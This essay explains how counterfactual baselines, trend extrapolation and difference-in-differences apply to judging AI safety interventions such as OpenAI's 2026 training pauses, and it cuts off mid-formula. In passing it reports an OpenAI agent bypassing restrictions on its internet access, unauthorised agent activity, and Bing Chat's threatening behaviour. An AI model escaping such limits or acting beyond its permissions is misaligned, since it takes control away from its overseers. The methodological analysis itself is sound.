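# Counterfactual baselines: judging whether AI safety and governance efforts changed a long-run trend

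## What a counterfactual baseline is and why AI makes one hard to find

A counterfactual baseline is the path an outcome would have taken without a given action. Medical researchers and economists have long relied on the idea, and anyone who judges efforts to steer artificial intelligence (AI) relies on it too. An *intervention* is an action meant to make AI safer or to change its course, such as a law, a pause in training, an export control or a research programme. Its *effect* is the observed outcome minus the baseline at the same date. The observed outcome is usually easy to look up, but the baseline never happened, so evaluators can only estimate it.

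In August 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it had halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. It said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Whether training stopped is a fact about the company's computers, but the claim "the pause slowed AI" depends on a comparison with something we can't observe, which is how capable OpenAI's models would have been in, say, December if training had carried on. If test scores kept climbing after August, they might have climbed faster without the halt, and if they flattened, they might have flattened anyway. The claim is also vague about whose AI slowed, since OpenAI's next model could arrive late while the best model in the world, from another company, arrives on time.

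### Potential outcomes

The usual notation for this problem goes back to Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set it out in a simplified form. Take a unit, which may be a patient, a school or a company, and two conditions that it could undergo. The unit then has two potential outcomes: Y(with), the value an observer would measure after the treatment, and Y(without), the value the observer would measure on the same unit at the same date after the alternative. The effect is the difference:

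effect = Y(with) − Y(without)

For the pause, the unit is OpenAI, and Y might be its best model's score on 31 December 2026. Because the pause happened, we will observe Y(with), and Y(without) is the counterfactual baseline. Nobody can observe both values for the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

The problem is easy to miss in everyday life. In Holland's example, a person who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on feels sure of knowing both outcomes, with and without the flick. But that confidence rests on the assumption that the lamp would otherwise have stayed dark. If it had been flickering on and off all evening, one flick of the switch would prove little. AI is closer to the flickering lamp, because capability was already changing quickly before anyone intervened.

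Holland describes two ways around the problem. Laboratory scientists often assume that a unit's untreated value stays the same over time, so they can use an earlier measurement for Y(without). Statisticians instead estimate an average effect over many units, E[Y(with)] − E[Y(without)], using treated units for the first term and untreated units for the second. Both methods depend on assumptions that no data can fully test, and neither suits AI well. The capability of the best models changes within a few months, so last year's score is a poor estimate of this year's untreated score. There is also only one worldwide frontier, so there are no other units to average over.

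### Two meanings of "baseline"

Evaluators also use "baseline" in a simpler sense, to mean a single measurement taken before an intervention. The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* describes establishing a baseline as collecting information about the situation before roll-out starts. That measurement stays fixed, while a counterfactual baseline keeps changing after the intervention.

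How much this matters is easy to see on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks, or standard tests. OpenAI's model o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024 and its o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025. Suppose a government had launched a programme to speed up AI in January 2025. Compared with the December measurement, the top score rose by 4.4 points, and the programme looks like a success. But Epoch AI puts the growth of the top score at 14 points a year since September 2024, which comes to about 4.6 points over those four months. Compared with that path, the imaginary programme achieved nothing. (Epoch AI's trend includes these same models, so the sum is an illustration and could not serve as a test.)

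### Naming the comparator

A baseline needs a more specific alternative than "without the intervention" because, as Holland stresses, the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. The specific alternative that a baseline assumes is its *comparator*.

Suppose a state passes a law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents, and companies file 60 reports in the first year. Without a law they would have volunteered 10, so the effect is 50 reports. But suppose legislators would have passed a weaker bill if this one had failed, and the weaker bill would have produced 45 reports. Compared with that bill, the effect is 15. Both figures are correct, but the first is useful for judging whether compulsory reporting is worthwhile, and the second for judging whether the campaign for the stronger bill was. An advocate who credits that campaign with 50 reports is comparing the law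 with no law instead of with the weaker bill.

The choice of baseline can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. A two-week halt in training presumably sets a company back compared with uninterrupted training. But if the company would otherwise have kept training, suffered a serious breach in the autumn and shut down for two months, the same halt puts it ahead. Which alternative was more likely depends on the company and its circumstances, and no statistical method can settle it. Under the UK guidance, evaluators who compare against "business as usual" should document, before the intervention begins, what that consists of. This is sensible advice for AI policy too, because evaluators who choose a comparator afterwards can easily pick one that suits the conclusion they prefer.

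### What there is to measure

The ECI is a convenient outcome measure because it puts models from different years on one scale. But its points have no natural unit, so a gain of five does not correspond to any particular task or danger. Epoch AI also dates models by their release, so a model withheld for four months after completion looks the same on the chart as one finished four months later. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) caution more generally, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that standardised benchmarks are often poor proxies for real-world effects.

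METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. According to Globaia's second-hand account of METR's results, the horizon rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, or about fifteen doublings. Epoch AI therefore uses the logarithm of the horizon, so that each doubling is an equal step and the trend is approximately straight. The tasks are heavily weighted towards software, so the measure is a weak guide to what models can do elsewhere, such as in a biology laboratory.

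*Compute*, the processing power available for training and running models, is an input to AI development. Export controls on chips act on it directly, so it is the natural place to look for their first effects. But measuring compute misses improvements in method that let developers get more from the same chips, and a count of chips owned does not show how many are in use.

Two useful measures of time, both in months, are often confused. *Lag* is how many months ago the leader had the level that the follower has now. *Delay* is how many months later someone reaches a level than they would have on the baseline. Anyone with the scores can calculate lag, but calculating delay also requires a counterfactual. A country's lag can grow because the leader sped up, even if the country itself wasn't delayed, and a policy that holds back leader and follower equally causes delay without changing the lag.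 Gaps also change for many reasons. For example, the performance gap between open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and closed ones reopened in 2025 after briefly closing the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). People could easily credit or blame a policy that began in 2025 for that change.

At a trend of 14 ECI points a year, a one-month delay amounts to about 1.2 points. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o3 is more than 3 points wide (145.3 to 148.5), so a single model's score is too imprecise to reveal a delay of one month.

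Incident counts are the closest measure of what safety policy tries to reduce, since they record harm or misconduct, but they also depend on how hard people look. By October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, after a broad review that followed a serious incident in July, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Without the review, many of those incidents might never have been counted. Companies also choose what to disclose. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft never published a report on the threatening behaviour of its Bing Chat assistant in 2023. A reporting law may therefore raise the recorded number of incidents while the true number falls.

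### Why AI is a hard case

HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's central guidance on evaluation, lists conditions that make a statistical comparison feasible. It helps if a policy reaches some people and not others, if it starts in phases, and if its effect is quick and large relative to other changes happening at the time. A simultaneous nationwide launch makes comparison harder. Much AI policy is harder still to evaluate this way, because a handful of companies build the most capable models and sell them worldwide, so a rule that binds those companies affects all of those models at once.

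The record is also short. Epoch AI's series of record-setting reasoning models has only four entries between September 2024 and mid-April 2025. HM Treasury warns that small samples can hide real effects and suggest false ones. An evaluator can't simply add earlier data, because the earlier trend had a different slope. Epoch AI finds that growth in the top ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% that October.

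Companies read draft laws and act before they take effect. If a developer adopts a safety practice a year early because it expects a requirement, part of the law's effect falls in the "before" period, and the law looks weaker than it was. If buyers instead rush to import chips ahead of a ban, they raise the "before" figure, and the later drop overstates the ban's effect.

Unaffected companies can be a misleading baseline because of *spillover*, an effect of the intervention on cases that were supposed to be untreated. When one laboratory pauses, customers and staff may move to its rivals, which then advance faster than they would have otherwise. The gap between the laboratory and its rivals then overstates how much the pause slowed it. Rivals may instead copy the precaution, in which case the gap understates the slowdown. Imbens and Rubin, in their textbook on causal inference, tie the use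 of multiple units to a stability assumption, which in its usual form requires that treating one unit does not affect the others' outcomes. This assumption is hard to believe in an industry where a few firms watch each other daily.

Several interventions also often happen at the same time. During its two-week pause in August, OpenAI was also hardening its research environments and expanding its monitoring, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. Even a perfect estimate of what changed at the company would therefore not isolate the effect of the pause. HM Treasury's diagram of what else can influence an outcome includes broader trends, coincidence and selection bias. Selection bias is a particular problem with voluntary pledges because the companies that sign may be the ones that would have taken care anyway.

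Finally, benchmarks become less useful as models improve. A benchmark *saturates* when the best models score near its maximum. Stanford HAI reports that models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test built to be hard for AI, and that evaluations meant to last for years now saturate in months. Saturation is worse for a counterfactual comparison than ordinary noise, because once the real model and its imagined counterpart would both score close to 100%, the difference between their scores approaches zero whatever the intervention did. Time horizons have a similar limit, since METR regards measurements above 16 hours as less reliable, according to Globaia.

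### How official evaluators rank the evidence

The UK Government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation*, a supplement to the Magenta Book, ranks research designs by how well each supports the claim that a policy caused a change. The ranking depends almost entirely on where the counterfactual comes from. The right-hand column below applies the ranking to AI.

| Design | Source of the counterfactual | Rating | What an AI case would need |
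|---|---|---|---|
| Random allocation | A control group chosen by lot | Strong | A lottery that decides which developers a rule covers |
| Matched comparison group, or difference-in-differences | Similar cases outside the policy, or cases whose outcomes moved in parallel beforehand | Strong | Comparable developers or countries outside the rule, with data from before and after |
| Unmatched comparison group | Whatever untreated cases are to hand | Weaker | Any other country or company |
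| Predicted versus actual | A model or trend for the treated case alone | Weaker | A long, steady series before the intervention |
| No comparison group | A measurement taken beforehand | Weaker, usually the weakest | Two scores |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in the treated one. An *interrupted time series* extends the trend from before an intervention and compares it with what followed. The supplement places it under "predicted versus actual", among the weaker designs. HM Treasury's main Magenta Book treats the two methods together and calls them a strong design when randomisation is impossible. The two documents differ less than they seem to, because HM Treasury bases its confidence on the control group, which reduces the dependence on the old trend continuing. Most claims about the pace of AI amount to extending a trend without a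 control group, so the higher rating does not apply to them.

The choice of evaluation design can change even the direction of a policy's estimated effect. In *Six Ways to Evaluate a Policy using R*, Mendez applied different designs to a Californian tobacco programme and got estimates ranging from a fall of 20 packs of cigarettes to a rise of 4.5.

Where no comparison is possible, HM Treasury recommends theory-based methods. Evaluators write down each step from the intervention to the expected outcome, collect evidence on every step, and try to rule out other explanations. For a training pause, the steps might be that chips sit idle, one model finishes training later, and that model is then released later. The early steps are much easier to establish than the last. These methods can support a claim that the intervention contributed to the outcome, but HM Treasury notes that none of them precisely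 measures the size of the effect.

The UK Government's guidance on "AI interventions" covers government's own use of AI, such as a chatbot on a public website or a tool that summarises documents for civil servants. It encourages departments to test these tools by, for example, giving one to half their staff at random and comparing the halves. This does not solve the problem for laws, pauses and export controls, which are interventions *on* AI that nobody is in a position to assign at random. The officials behind the ranking foresaw this kind of difficulty with policies that start everywhere at once. They accept that a valid comparison group may then be impossible to find, but they hold the evidence to the same standard. The lack of a comparison group explains why the evidence is weak, but does not justify stronger conclusions than the design supports.

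## Extending the trend from before the intervention

If there is no untreated company or country to compare with, an evaluator can extend the trend from before the intervention and see how far later scores depart from it. People usually do this by pointing at a chart. Writing the trend as an equation makes the argument easier to check, because the evaluator has to state which scores the trend was fitted to and how wrong it could be.

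### The interrupted time series model

The usual equation is:

y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D + error

Here y is the outcome, such as the top ECI score, t is the date in years from some starting point, and T is the date of the intervention. D is a switch that equals 0 before T and 1 afterwards. The other terms are:

- a, the level of the outcome at the starting point
- b, the slope before the intervention, in points a year
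- c, the jump up or down at the moment of the intervention
- d, the change in slope afterwards, so that the new slope is b + d
- the error, which is whatever scatters individual scores around the line, such as measurement noise or one unusually good model

Before T, the switch removes the c and d terms, leaving a + bt. After T, a + bt is the counterfactual baseline, and the effect at date t is c + d(t − T).

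Suppose the top ECI score has been rising by 14 points a year when a licensing law takes effect. Companies immediately withdraw their best models, which lowers the top score by 2 points (c = −2), and the score then grows by only 11 points a year (d = −3). Two years later the effect is −2 + (−3 × 2) = −8 points, or about seven months of progress at the old rate. A law that changed only the slope would have no visible effect on its first day, so an early evaluation would probably miss it. A short training pause, by contrast, stops growth for a few weeks but doesn't change the slope afterward, which leaves a fixed gap (a negative c) unless the company catches up later.

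For time horizons, y is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon, so b is the number of doublings a year and c = −1 means the horizon has halved.

The estimates of a and b come entirely from the data before T, because the c and d terms can absorb any later change in level or slope. Ten more years of scores after T would improve an evaluator's estimate of the new trend a lot without improving the projection of the old one.

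### How wrong the projected line could be

A prediction interval is the range in which a new score should fall if the old trend has continued. For a straight line it extends this far on either side:

k × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − m)²/S)

In this formula, n is the number of earlier scores, m is their average date, and s is their typical scatter around the line. S is the sum of the squared differences between each score's date and m. The multiplier k depends on the confidence level and the length of the series. For a 95% interval, it is about 2 when the series is long and larger when it is short.

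The 1 under the root sign covers the scatter of the new score, which would remain even if the evaluator knew the true line. The 1/n covers uncertainty about the line's height. The last term covers uncertainty about its slope, so the interval widens with distance from the middle of the data. If the estimated slope is one point a year too steep, the line is one point too high one year after the middle of the data and three points too high after three years.

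For example, eight record-setting models might be released at three-month intervals, with scores that scatter around the line by one ECI point, which is about the uncertainty in Epoch AI's score for o3 alone. The 95% interval would then be ±3.1 points for a model released three months after the last one, ±3.8 points after a year and ±5.1 points after two years. At 14 points a year, ±3.8 points means the evaluator can't place the baseline to within three months in either direction.

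The intervals should be even wider than the formula gives. It assumes that the errors are independent, but successive models from one company share data and methods, so their scores tend to fall on the same side of the trend line. It also assumes that the true trend is straight.

### The start date can decide the answer

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) illustrates the difficulty of extending a trend. It lists a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. It estimates that the horizon doubles every 196.5 days if the fit starts in 2019, but every 88.6 days if the fit starts in 2024.

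The projected horizon after twelve months is 320 minutes × 2^(365 ÷ doubling time in days). The slower rate gives 1.86 doublings and a horizon of about 19 hours in November 2026. The faster rate gives 4.12 doublings and about 93 hours.

Suppose a treaty on AI development took effect in December 2025, and the best model a year after Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 40 hours. The table compares that result with each baseline, including a third that METR fitted to data from 2023 onwards.

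| Data in the fit | Doubling time | Projected horizon, November 2026 | A 40-hour model would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196.5 days | 19 hours | about 7 months ahead |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 37 hours | roughly on trend |
| 2024 onwards | 88.6 days | 93 hours | about 3½ months behind |

An opponent of the treaty could use the first row to argue that it failed, and a supporter could use the last to argue that it worked. Neither would have made an arithmetical mistake. (METR's present tasks could not settle the dispute anyway, since all of these horizons lie above the 16 hours at which its measurements become unreliable.)

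Each start date is reasonable. A long series includes more models, which makes the estimate more stable, but it mixes the current period with one in which developers worked differently. A short series describes the current period better but rests on fewer models. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. METR noted at the time that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported the idea. The January update added more long tasks and removed some flawed ones, and it made the faster pace much more credible.

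The faster pace may not last. The same post puts current growth at about tenfold a year and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending on compute, presumably because a company can multiply a small budget item many times over but can't keep doing so once the item is large. If the prediction is right, growth will slow even without any policy, and every AI law that takes effect in those years will look effective when compared with a trend line fitted from 2024.

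An evaluator can use the ECI to test how large an error this method can produce, by pretending that an intervention took place on a date when none did and extending the earlier trend from there. Epoch AI finds that growth in the top score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. If growth since then has been about 14 points a year, it was about 7.4 points a year before. Extending the earlier trend for a year from April 2024 would therefore have given a score nearly 7 points too low, and any law passed that month would seem to have sped AI up by almost half a year's progress at the new rate. Because the method can produce a false effect of that size, an evaluator should not put much faith in an estimate of 3 points for a real intervention.

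The trend also changed at different times on the two main measures. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in time horizons to October 2024, six months after the one in the ECI, so a policy introduced in summer 2024 would come after the break in the ECI but before the break in time horizons. Someone who tries every possible break date and keeps the one with the largest change in slope will often find a "break" in pure noise. The evidence for a break therefore has to be stronger when the date was picked from the data than when it was set by a law. Evaluators of a policy avoid this problem because they know T in advance. They still have to choose where the series starts, and they should either do so before they see the results or report results for several starting points.

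### Could anyone have seen the 2026 pauses?

At a trend of 14 ECI points a year, a worldwide two-week halt in frontier progress would leave the frontier 14 × 14/365, or about 0.5 points, below trend. That is barely larger than the 0.4-point revision to OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI listed at 142.3 in one edition of its table and 142.7 in a later one, although the model had not changed. Such revisions can happen because the ECI uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark on one scale, as hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. New results for some models can therefore change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and with it the scores of older models.

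On METR's measure, a two-week delay shortens the time horizon by about 5% if the horizon doubles every 196.5 days, and by about 10% if it doubles every 88.6 days. A model that would have had a ten-hour horizon would instead have one of about 9 to 9.5 hours.

OpenAI's pauses were much narrower than a worldwide halt. The two-week pause in August covered only part of the company's training, although its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The second pause came after an agent in a training run bypassed restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. Press Trust of India (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It has since resumed training. Other developers were free to continue during both pauses.

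If the work OpenAI stopped in August normally produces a third of its gains, the two-week stop would have left the company less than 0.2 points below its own trend. The effect on the top score worldwide could be zero, because another company's model may hold the record when OpenAI releases its next one.

The eight-model example gives a rough idea of how long a halt would have to be to show up. For an even chance of detection, the true loss has to equal the distance from the line to the edge of the prediction interval. If an evaluator judges by the next model alone, the loss has to be 3.1 points. It has to be only about 2.2 points if the evaluator waits two years for eight more models and can safely assume that the slope returned to exactly its earlier value.

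| What stops | Judged by the next model | Judged by eight more models over two years |
|---|---|---|
| All work at the frontier | about 12 weeks | about 8 weeks |
| Work that produces a third of the gains | about 35 weeks | about 24 weeks |

These lengths give an even chance of detection. For an 80% chance of detecting a complete halt from the next model, the halt would need to last about 16 weeks. The second row applies to the scores of a single company, which releases fewer record-setting models than the industry does, so the true lengths are probably greater.

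OpenAI's August pause falls well short of every figure in the table, and the September pause would come close only if it was both long and nearly complete. A capability chart would show no dent whether the pauses delayed OpenAI by their full length or not at all. Citing such a chart as proof that pausing is futile is the same mistake as attributing the next disappointing score to the pauses.

Company schedules would be more informative. If OpenAI had recorded in July when each training run was due to finish, the difference between the planned and actual dates would give the delay to those runs in days, with no need to infer it from benchmark scores. Schedules also slip for other reasons, but a record kept in days would at least show a slip of two weeks.

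### When the baseline is already bending

This section has so far treated the old trend as a straight line with an uncertain slope. A harder case arose in 2026, when it seemed possible that progress at one leading developer had been speeding up before anyone tried to slow it.

The first hints came from a single model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was released in early 2026 and seemed to be ahead of trend on agentic coding tasks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, pointed out that one data point barely changes the best estimate of a trend, and that Anthropic had been lagging on the ECI and might just have caught up. Anthropic might also have used an unusually large amount of compute for this model, which would bring future capability forward without making the next model arrive any faster. In the equation, a one-off increase in compute is a positive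 c, while AI that speeds up research is a positive d. Distinguishing them requires more than one score after the break.

Todd said in advance that if the acceleration was real, Mythos Preview should have a horizon of around 6 hours at an 80% success rate. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, puts it at 4 hours on METR's chart. That was still far above earlier models, so the result did little to show whether the acceleration was real.

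Much better data came in the autumn. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether progress there had accelerated and how much of the acceleration came from AI. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews and an examination of internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

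METR's central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The AECI combines Epoch AI's public data with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The two sets overlap little, so AECI scores aren't comparable with public ones, but their growth can still be compared between periods. The Indian Express reported that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is a ratio of slopes, (b + d)/b, so the estimate of d is 0.9 times the old slope. Put another way, Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in a year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025, according to a METR comparison reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

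METR's overall judgement is close to this figure but less precise. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the March 2024 to October 2025 rate. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

#### How firm the 1.9 is

The confidence interval reflects only the scatter of the scores under one set of analytical choices. Under other choices, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the gap may exist because the figures for Anthropic's earlier models are too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

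The ratio depends heavily on the growth rate before October 2025. If Anthropic's true rate in that period was a quarter faster than the AECI indicates, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.5 with no change in the recent data. METR lists an unusually low growth rate between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons it might be overstating the acceleration, in a summary that uncutnews.ch republished in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Naam makes a similar point about the public record, where he attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to the company catching up. METR's summary also gives reasons it might be understating the change, including signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

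Outsiders also can't see some of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to say that Anthropic had done so. METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also refused a small number of requests for data. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but readers still have to take the best support for the number on trust. METR at least had no financial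 stake in the answer and was free to publish its conclusions.

One episode suggests that the outside check was worth having. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It means very little for an estimate this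 uncertain to fall just under or just over a threshold.

#### What caused the bend

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute could still have kept growing and contributing to better models without its growth speeding up in late 2025. The finding counts against one of Todd's explanations, the unusually large training run, at least for the year as a whole.

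METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It also thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The 80% estimate implies a counterfactual baseline for Anthropic without AI assistance. If the company now progresses at twice its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, that baseline is about 1.2 times the old rate.

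The guess rests partly on interviews and on staff reports of their own productivity, which METR found hard to interpret. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead inferred from an eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Naam, however, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that a faster increase in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Their finding need not contradict METR's, because money also pays for staff, data and experiments, none of which counts as training compute. But it suggests that 80% is in the upper part of a wide range.

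#### What this does to a baseline

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow how fast they improve their models. If Anthropic acts on this and its AECI growth over the next year is 1.5 times the rate from before October 2025, the slowdown would have failed when judged against that earlier trend. But growth would be about a fifth slower than the trend since October 2025. The result would also be just about consistent with no change in pace, because 1.5 is the lower end of METR's interval.

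If Anthropic continues at its recent pace, in twelve months it should make about 23 months' worth of progress at the old rate, but the interval runs from 18 to 34 months. A baseline with a 16-month range can't reveal the effect of a policy that delays progress by two or three months.

A straight line may also be the wrong shape for the baseline. If better AI speeds up AI research, progress accelerates as AI improves, and a line fitted to the recent past will fall below the true baseline. Suppose a company's rate of progress climbs steadily from 14 to 28 points a year over one year, for a gain of 21 points. Extending the average slope predicts another 21 points the next year, but if the rate keeps climbing steadily to 42, the company would gain 35 points without any intervention. A law that held the gain to 28 would have cut that year's progress by a fifth, but an evaluator using the straight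 line would conclude that the law had added 7 points.

An evaluator could add a curved term to the equation, but a curve fitted to a handful of models is far less certain than a line, and its uncertainty grows faster as the forecast extends further. The data needed to choose between a line and a curve don't exist yet. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop capabilities progress within twelve months, but it changed its mind about them several times as new information came in, and says it isn't confident in its conclusion.

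### What public scores leave out

This bend is not obvious from publicly available models. Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. The score rose 17 points in thirteen months, while a trend of 14 points a year predicts a rise of about 15. The two-point difference is well inside the interval in the eight-model example.

Zvi Mowshowitz concedes on his blog, thezvi, that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and that the rate otherwise stayed the same. He thinks Anthropic's internal models rule this out. METR had data on three unreleased models whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. Including recent internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

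The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in either, so the internal models add less to the estimate than Mowshowitz's argument might suggest. The larger gap, between 1.9 for Anthropic and an industry frontier that looks roughly on trend, can be explained by Anthropic starting behind the leader. A company in that position can grow at twice its former rate for a while without raising the top score much, because a competitor holds the top score until the company catches up.

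Unreleased models cause a more basic problem when evaluating a pause. Epoch AI goes by release dates, so if companies respond to a safety scare by finishing models on time but keeping them in-house, the public series flattens even though nobody has slowed down. A delay in releases is the right measure for a policy meant to keep dangerous tools from the public. But it could wrongly suggest that a policy meant to slow development had worked, since developers would still be using the unreleased models for their own research.

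### Benchmarks and real work

Naam objects that all of these lines overstate what AI can do outside a test. Benchmark tasks need answers that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they tend to be tidier than ordinary work. OpenAI and Google have both published data on how often their models succeed at real tasks set by their own staff. From these data, Naam estimates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

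He compares these with the horizons that benchmark scores imply, using a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. After a tenfold correction, the estimates would still be three or four times too long.

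For a before-and-after comparison, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is changing. If real horizons were always one thirty-third of benchmark horizons, their line on a logarithmic chart would be about five doublings lower but have the same slope, and a pause would affect both lines equally. Naam claims that the gap is growing. He finds that the real-task horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. If that is generally true, b is too steep in every example above that uses benchmark scores, at least as a description of useful work.

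Four months at one company is weak evidence for such a general claim. OpenAI also revised its method between its first data release in September and its second in November. Staff choose which tasks to give a model, and people tend to give better models harder work, which can hold the success rate down even as models improve. METR lists the AECI's focus on checkable tasks as a reason for possible overstatement, and evidence that the AECI has sometimes lagged behind growth in real-world impact as a reason for possible understatement.

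Naam's figures are also hard to interpret because they cover June to October 2026, which includes both of OpenAI's pauses. Someone who wanted to show that pausing works could mark August and September on his chart and attribute the slow growth to the pauses. Naam attributes it to the difference between tests and real work, which would have existed without the pauses. The series has too few months before August to distinguish between the two explanations. If OpenAI kept publishing it every month using the same method, it would be a better record than the ECI for judging the next pause, because it would provide twelve readings a year from the only company that paused.

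## Comparing with places and companies that were not affected

An evaluator who extends an old trend has to assume that nothing but the policy would have changed it. A comparison group lets the evaluator assume less. If some other event speeds up or slows down progress everywhere, places and companies the policy didn't cover will show the change too, and the evaluator can subtract it.

### Difference-in-differences

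Suppose country A starts requiring developers to publish safety tests with every new model, and country B does not. Evaluators record the share of new models with published tests in the year before the law and the year after.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (law) | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| Country B (no law) | 50% | 65% | +15 points |

Comparing country A before and after the law gives an estimated effect of 30 points, while comparing the two countries afterwards gives only 5. Difference-in-differences subtracts B's change from A's, which gives an effect of 30 − 15 = 15 points and a counterfactual baseline of 55% for A. The two countries don't need to start at the same level, because a constant gap between them cancels out.

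They do need *parallel trends*, meaning that without the law A's share would have risen by the same 15 points as B's. Nobody can test this directly, so evaluators usually check whether the two countries' shares changed by similar amounts before the law. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but this can't prove that the trends would have stayed parallel.

The answer also depends on the scale used to measure growth. B's share grew by 30% of its starting value. If A's had grown in the same proportion, it would have reached 52%, making the effect 18 points. The scale can matter far more for time horizons. Suppose one company's horizon rises from 8 hours to 16 while its rival's rises from 1 hour to 2. The estimated effect of a policy that applied only to the first company would be 7 hours if growth is measured in hours, but zero if it is measured in doublings, because both horizons doubled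 once.

### Building a synthetic California

Parallel trends failed in a real case from tobacco control. In November 1988 Californians passed Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for health education and anti-smoking advertising. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller estimated its effect on cigarette sales in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*. Between 1980 and 1988, annual sales fell by 30.1 packs per person in California and by 22.4 packs in their 38 comparison states. Difference-in-differences applied to those years would show a cut of 7.7 packs per person, even though the programme did not yet exist.

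Synthetic control is meant for this situation. It compares the treated case with an average of untreated cases, weighted to match the treated case before the intervention. Abadie and his co-authors removed from their pool of untreated cases four states that had introduced large tobacco programmes of their own, seven that had raised cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents, and the District of Columbia. That left 38 states, with data from 1970 to 2000.

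Next come the weights. The baseline for California in any year is:

w₁ × sales in state 1 + w₂ × sales in state 2 + … + w₃₈ × sales in state 38

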